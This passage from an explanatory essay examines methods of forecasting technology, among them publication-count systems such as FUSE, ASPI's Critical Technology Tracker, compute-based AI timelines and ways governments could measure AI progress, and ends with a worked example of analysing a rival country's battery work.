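or zero if f is below r or below 1. A term that goes from 5 papers to 10 scores 0.45, and one that goes from 10 to 100 scores 0.89. The best version of the system, forecasting from 2003 to 2007, had a correlation of 0.39 with the actual scores, so it explained about 15% of the variation. Reading the full text helped more than looking only at authors, citations and other catalogue data. But a simple group of indicators, the yearly numbers of papers, authors and institutions, did almost as well as the best group drawn from the text.

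A moderately good indicator can produce mostly false alarms if few fields are emerging. *A Reasoning-based Framework for the Computation of Technical Emergence* (Alexander, 2013) gives an example from SRI's system in which 85% of emerging concepts scored above a threshold, as did 54% of the others. Suppose 50 of 1,000 concepts are emerging. The indicator then flags about 43 of those and 513 of the rest, so only 8% of the concepts it flags are emerging. SRI combined several indicators to improve on this.

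The BAE and Columbia evaluations tested predictions about word use, not about how well any technology worked, so their results cannot show whether FUSE gave early warning of capability. The choice was practical, because software can count thousands of terms but nobody has performance records for thousands of technologies.

For IARPA, Sylak-Glassman, Williams and Gupta (2016) interviewed intended users of forecasting tools at 11 federal bodies, including the CIA, and reported the results in *Current and Potential Use of Technology Forecasting Tools in the Federal Government*. The staff distrusted automated forecasts and wanted an analyst to interpret any result before it reached a decision-maker. They already had too much to read, and needed help keeping up with existing technology more than they needed predictions. A system that is wrong two times in five might still help choose which fields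 a specialist should read about next. By 2020 IARPA's *Anticipatory Intelligence* page listed FUSE as past research.

Researchers have continued to build such systems. Kwon, Youtie and Porter (2020), in *Interdisciplinary Knowledge Combinations and Emerging Technological Topics*, use a score that requires a term to grow at least 1.5 times as fast as its field and appear in at least seven papers from at least two organisations. Porter, Garner and colleagues (2018), in *National nanotechnology research prominence*, applied a score of this kind to nanotechnology and ranked China first, followed by the United States, South Korea, India and Iran. Cauthen, Rai and colleagues trained a program to tell emerging technologies from growing ones using only their paper counts. It was right 84.6% of the time on average, but they tested it on only six technologies. Ghaemmaghami, Schiffauerova and Ebadi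 (2022), in *Detecting Emerging Technologies in Artificial Intelligence Scientific Ecosystem Using an Indicator-based Model*, note that researchers still have not agreed on which indicators show emergence.

### The Critical Technology Tracker

ASPI's tracker is simpler than FUSE and much better known. ASPI's *Methodology* (2024) explains that ASPI takes the highly cited papers from the Web of Science database and counts them fractionally. It also compares countries by H-index, the largest number h for which a country has h papers with at least h citations each. If different countries lead on the two measures, ASPI considers the race too close to call.

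The tracker includes a rating of "technology monopoly risk" for each technology. The rating is high if the leading country has at least three times the runner-up's share of top papers and at least eight of the world's ten leading institutions. In the 2026 update, which covers papers from 2021 to 2025, China led in 69 of 74 technologies and had a high rating in 41, up from 33 a year earlier, according to The Strategist.

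That increase is less dramatic than it sounds. The two periods share four of their five years, and papers from 2025 had little time to collect citations before the update. A small change in China's lead, such as from 2.9 times to 3.1, can also move a technology into a different category. The number of leading institutions depends partly on what ASPI counts as one institution. For example, it splits the University of California into separate universities but counts the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which has more than 100 institutes, as one.

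The tracker has had some successes. Iran ranked fourth in papers on drones and swarming robots for 2011–2015, several years before Russia began using Iranian drones in Ukraine. But a top-five list for 74 technologies has 370 places, so some are bound to match later events by chance. The same update puts Iran ahead of the United States in smart materials and biofuels, and India ahead of the United States in 16 technologies.

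ASPI also argues that China's advance in AI was foreseeable from the tracker, which has some merit. Until the latest update, the tracker showed the United States with a narrow research lead in natural language processing, the field behind chatbots. Tests of the models in early 2025 showed a roughly similar American lead.

Other results match real capability poorly. The August 2024 update put China ahead in research on space launch, but that year the American company SpaceX made about twice as many orbital launches as all of China. China also leads in research on advanced aircraft engines, but its C919 airliner uses engines from a French-American company. In batteries, by contrast, China leads in both papers and production.

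Critics have questioned both the counts and the conclusions drawn from them. In *ASPI critical technology tracker*, RoboAusNet asks how easily researchers can game citations. Zhang (2023), in *Chinese tech dominance more myth than reality*, doubts that China's centralised system will use its research effectively and considers grassroots entrepreneurship essential to breakthroughs. In *Global Competitiveness*, an American assessment that also relied on papers, NNCTA acknowledges that it had too little information about production and skilled people.

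ASPI replies that it measures research effort, which it expects to turn into capability later. Its 2024 report has a section on fields where China's capability is behind its research and fields where it is ahead. "Research effort" is a fair description of the data, but some of ASPI's conclusions go further. The Strategist's article on the 2026 update says that in many fields, countries should now focus on avoiding dependence on China rather than competing with it, but a lead in cited papers is too weak a basis for giving up on a field.

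ASPI already has the data for a better test. According to Coughter, the United States led research in 60 of 64 technologies in 2003–2007, and China led in 57 of them in 2019–2023. An analyst could find which country has the best measured performance in each technology today, then check whether the old research rankings predicted this better than a guess that the countries that performed best in 2007 would stay in front.

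### How accurate technology forecasts have been

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. In 2002 Richard Albright asked a panel of experts to judge the list. They found that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, compared with about 80% of those in computing and communications. Albright attributed the better results in computing to long, steady improvements in chips and other components. These were trends in performance rather than in numbers of publications or patents, and forecasters could project them forward.

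Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) compared the accuracy of forecasts made by different methods. Of the nine features they examined, only the method and the length of the forecast clearly affected accuracy, with short-term forecasts more accurate than long-term ones. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all. Mullins had published a related study in 2012 for the Tauri Group, a consultancy, and co-wrote the 2013 study, so the two are not independent.

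These results do not show that paper and patent counts work, because "quantitative" also covers trends in speed, cost and efficiency. They do suggest using specialists to judge whether a goal is achievable and performance trends to estimate when. *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly reports that combining quantitative analysis with human judgement has generally worked better. Among document counts, research proposals and papers are likely to give earlier signals than patents, according to *Emerging technologies* (2010), a review of measures for government monitoring.

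### Forecasting the counts themselves

Forecasting tournaments, in which people estimate probabilities and organisers later score them, have sometimes included questions about counts. On the website Metaculus, forecasters were asked how many papers on subjects such as reinforcement learning would appear on arXiv over a set period. Such questions are attractive because they can be resolved quickly and with little dispute.

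When a count grows steadily, a forecaster can predict next year's figure by doing little more than extending a line, without knowing whether the papers contain anything important. The same forecaster may do badly at predicting capability. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of AI performance. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%.

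In a larger tournament in 2022, forecasters estimated the chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The median estimate was 2.3% among superforecasters, who had excellent records on other questions, and 8.6% among AI specialists. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025. All of these forecasters could have looked up the figures for AI papers and investment, which had been growing for years.

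Organisers could test directly whether a count is informative by asking forecasters conditional questions. For example, they could ask how likely a benchmark score is to double if the number of AI papers grows by 20%, and how likely it is if the number doesn't grow at all. If forecasters answer 60% and 58%, they evidently consider the count nearly useless for predicting the score. If they answer 60% and 20%, the count is worth watching, provided later results support their forecasts.

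### Forecasting AI from compute and spending

The best-known forecasts of AI from its inputs use training compute. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when somebody could afford to train a "transformative" system, meaning one with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution. The method compares the compute such a system would need with the compute a developer could buy. In a simplified version, the waiting time in years is

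log₂(R/C) ÷ (s + h + a)

R is the compute required and C is the compute available now. The other letters are doublings per year in spending on the largest training run (s), computation per dollar (h) and the efficiency of training methods (a).

Cotra assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would double about every two and a half years, that methods would double in efficiency every two to three years, and that after 2025 spending would double every two years. Together these give about 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 doublings a year. If the required compute is a billion times what is available, or 30 doublings, reaching it would take 23 years. With Epoch AI's later estimate that methods double in efficiency every eight months, the total rises to 2.4 doublings a year and the time falls to about 12 years.

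The required compute is far more uncertain. Cotra considered several comparisons with biology, from the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations, to all the computation in the history of evolution, about 10⁴¹. At 1.3 doublings a year, growing from the lower figure to the higher takes 43 years. Cotra's median date of about 2050 therefore depended heavily on the weight given to each comparison, much as a country's rank depends on the weights in an index.

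By 2026 it was possible to check parts of Cotra's forecast, though not yet the median date itself. Cotra had expected the largest training run to cost about $1 billion in 2025, reasonably close to Epoch AI's estimate of roughly $490 million for training Grok 4 that year. The forecast assumed that methods would improve much more slowly than they did. Its lowest compute estimate based on biology, taken literally, was too low, since Grok 4 used about 500 times that much compute without bringing a new industrial revolution. In 2022 Cotra moved the median date earlier, to about 2040, partly because a system that could automate AI research now seemed sufficient.

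A shorter-term prediction, that AI progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, had not come true by November 2026. Input models have been better at showing that rapid progress was affordable than at predicting which abilities would arrive or when the pace would change. They still have a clear advantage over paper counts because each assumption is a number that forecasters can correct with later evidence.

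### What governments could measure instead

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that governments were learning about AI too slowly, and mostly from the companies that made it. They proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure directly what AI systems can do and how they affect society, starting with small pilot projects. Much of what they proposed now exists in some form.

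| Measure | Cost | Delay | How easily companies can distort it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests of models | High, for skilled testers and computing | Days to months | Moderate, since they control early access | Models they withhold, and skills nobody tests |
| Compute and data-centre records | Moderate | Weeks to months | Low for buildings, higher for use | What the computers are doing, and better methods |
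| Company reports on internal use | Low for governments | About a quarter | High, unless someone audits them | Whatever the company does not ask or disclose |
| Staff movements | Low | Weeks to a year | Low | Why people moved, and what they achieve |

Britain created the first government body for testing advanced AI in 2023, with £100 million of initial funding, and the United States soon followed. Their joint test of Kimi K3 in 2026 showed a large gap in hacking ability that public ratings had not shown. Such tests have the same faults as other AI tests, and testers can test unreleased models only if companies let them or the law requires it.

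Compute is easier to observe because large data centres need land, electricity and cooling. Epoch AI estimates their capacity from satellite images and planning permits. An Nvidia H100 chip, with its share of cooling and networking, uses about 1.4 kilowatts, so a 100-megawatt site can run roughly 70,000 of them. If each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 35% of it, the site could complete a training run of about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Satellite images cannot show whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions.

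Some governments require developers to disclose compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model's training passes 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 American executive order required reports above 10²⁶, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Fixed thresholds become less useful as methods improve. DeepSeek-V3 outscored Llama 3.1-405B, although its training compute was well below the European threshold and Llama's was well above it. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, but only if it knows about them.

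Internal use may give the earliest warning of AI that speeds up AI research, since companies use their models before selling them. A California law passed in 2025 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It does not require them to report how much research the models are doing. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in 2025, they said they used Claude in about 60% of their work and that it had raised their productivity by about 50%.

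Such opinions can be badly wrong. In a 2025 experiment, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks by 16 experienced programmers. The programmers believed the tools had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with them. Newer tools may well give a different result, but an opinion survey would not reliably show whether they do. Governments could ask companies for the results of similar experiments, or for the share of a fixed set of research tasks that models complete without help.

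Staff movements can reveal where researchers expect progress. The investment firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way. Differences in company size can explain part of such a ratio, and pay also influences people's choices. ASPI tracks researchers' careers through ORCID, a register of academic identities, but it can follow only those who register and keep their records complete. Such registers are likely to miss many people in companies that publish little.

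### Papers flat, patents rising, spending doubled

Suppose a government analyst is tracking a rival country's work on a new kind of battery. Over two years, the number of papers has stayed flat, patent grants have risen by 30% and reported investment has doubled to $4 billion. The analyst's minister wants to know whether the rival is about to pull ahead.

The analyst should start with the money. If $1.2 billion of the new total went on buying existing companies, only $2.8 billion is left for research and factories. If prices also rose by 20%, that $2.8 billion buys what $2.3 billion would have bought two years earlier. Assuming the original $2 billion included no acquisitions, real spending on research and factories has risen by about 17%, not 100%. The rise in patents mostly reflects applications from several years ago, so the new money cannot have caused much of it, though a faster patent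 office or a new subsidy might have. The flat paper count could mean that research has stalled, that companies have stopped publishing, or that authors now describe the work in different words.

| Possible conclusion | Support from the counts | Observation that would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Real effort has increased | Fairly good | Audited spending on research, adjusted for prices |
| Companies are keeping more work secret | Weak | Whether known researchers still work on the battery but no longer publish |
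| The battery is improving faster | Weak | Energy stored per kilogram in cells from successive years |
| The rival is ahead | None | The same test on both countries' best cells |
| Electric aircraft are close | None | The energy an aircraft needs, compared with the current level and improvement rate |

The analyst can put rough numbers on the third conclusion. Suppose the analyst initially saw a 30% chance that improvement had sped up, and this pattern of counts appears in 15% of cases where it has and 10% of cases where it hasn't. The counts then raise the probability only to 39%. Now suppose a laboratory buys cells from each of the last four years and runs a test that indicates a speed-up in 80% of real cases and 10% of others. A positive result would raise the probability from 39% to 84%, and a negative one would lower it to 13%.

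These probabilities are invented, but the analyst can replace them with estimates and see whether the answer changes. Buying and testing the cells would cost very little compared with the rival's $4 billion. If the rival does not sell its best cells, the test gives only a lower limit on what it can do. The analyst should then look at the factory's equipment orders and at where its engineers have gone.
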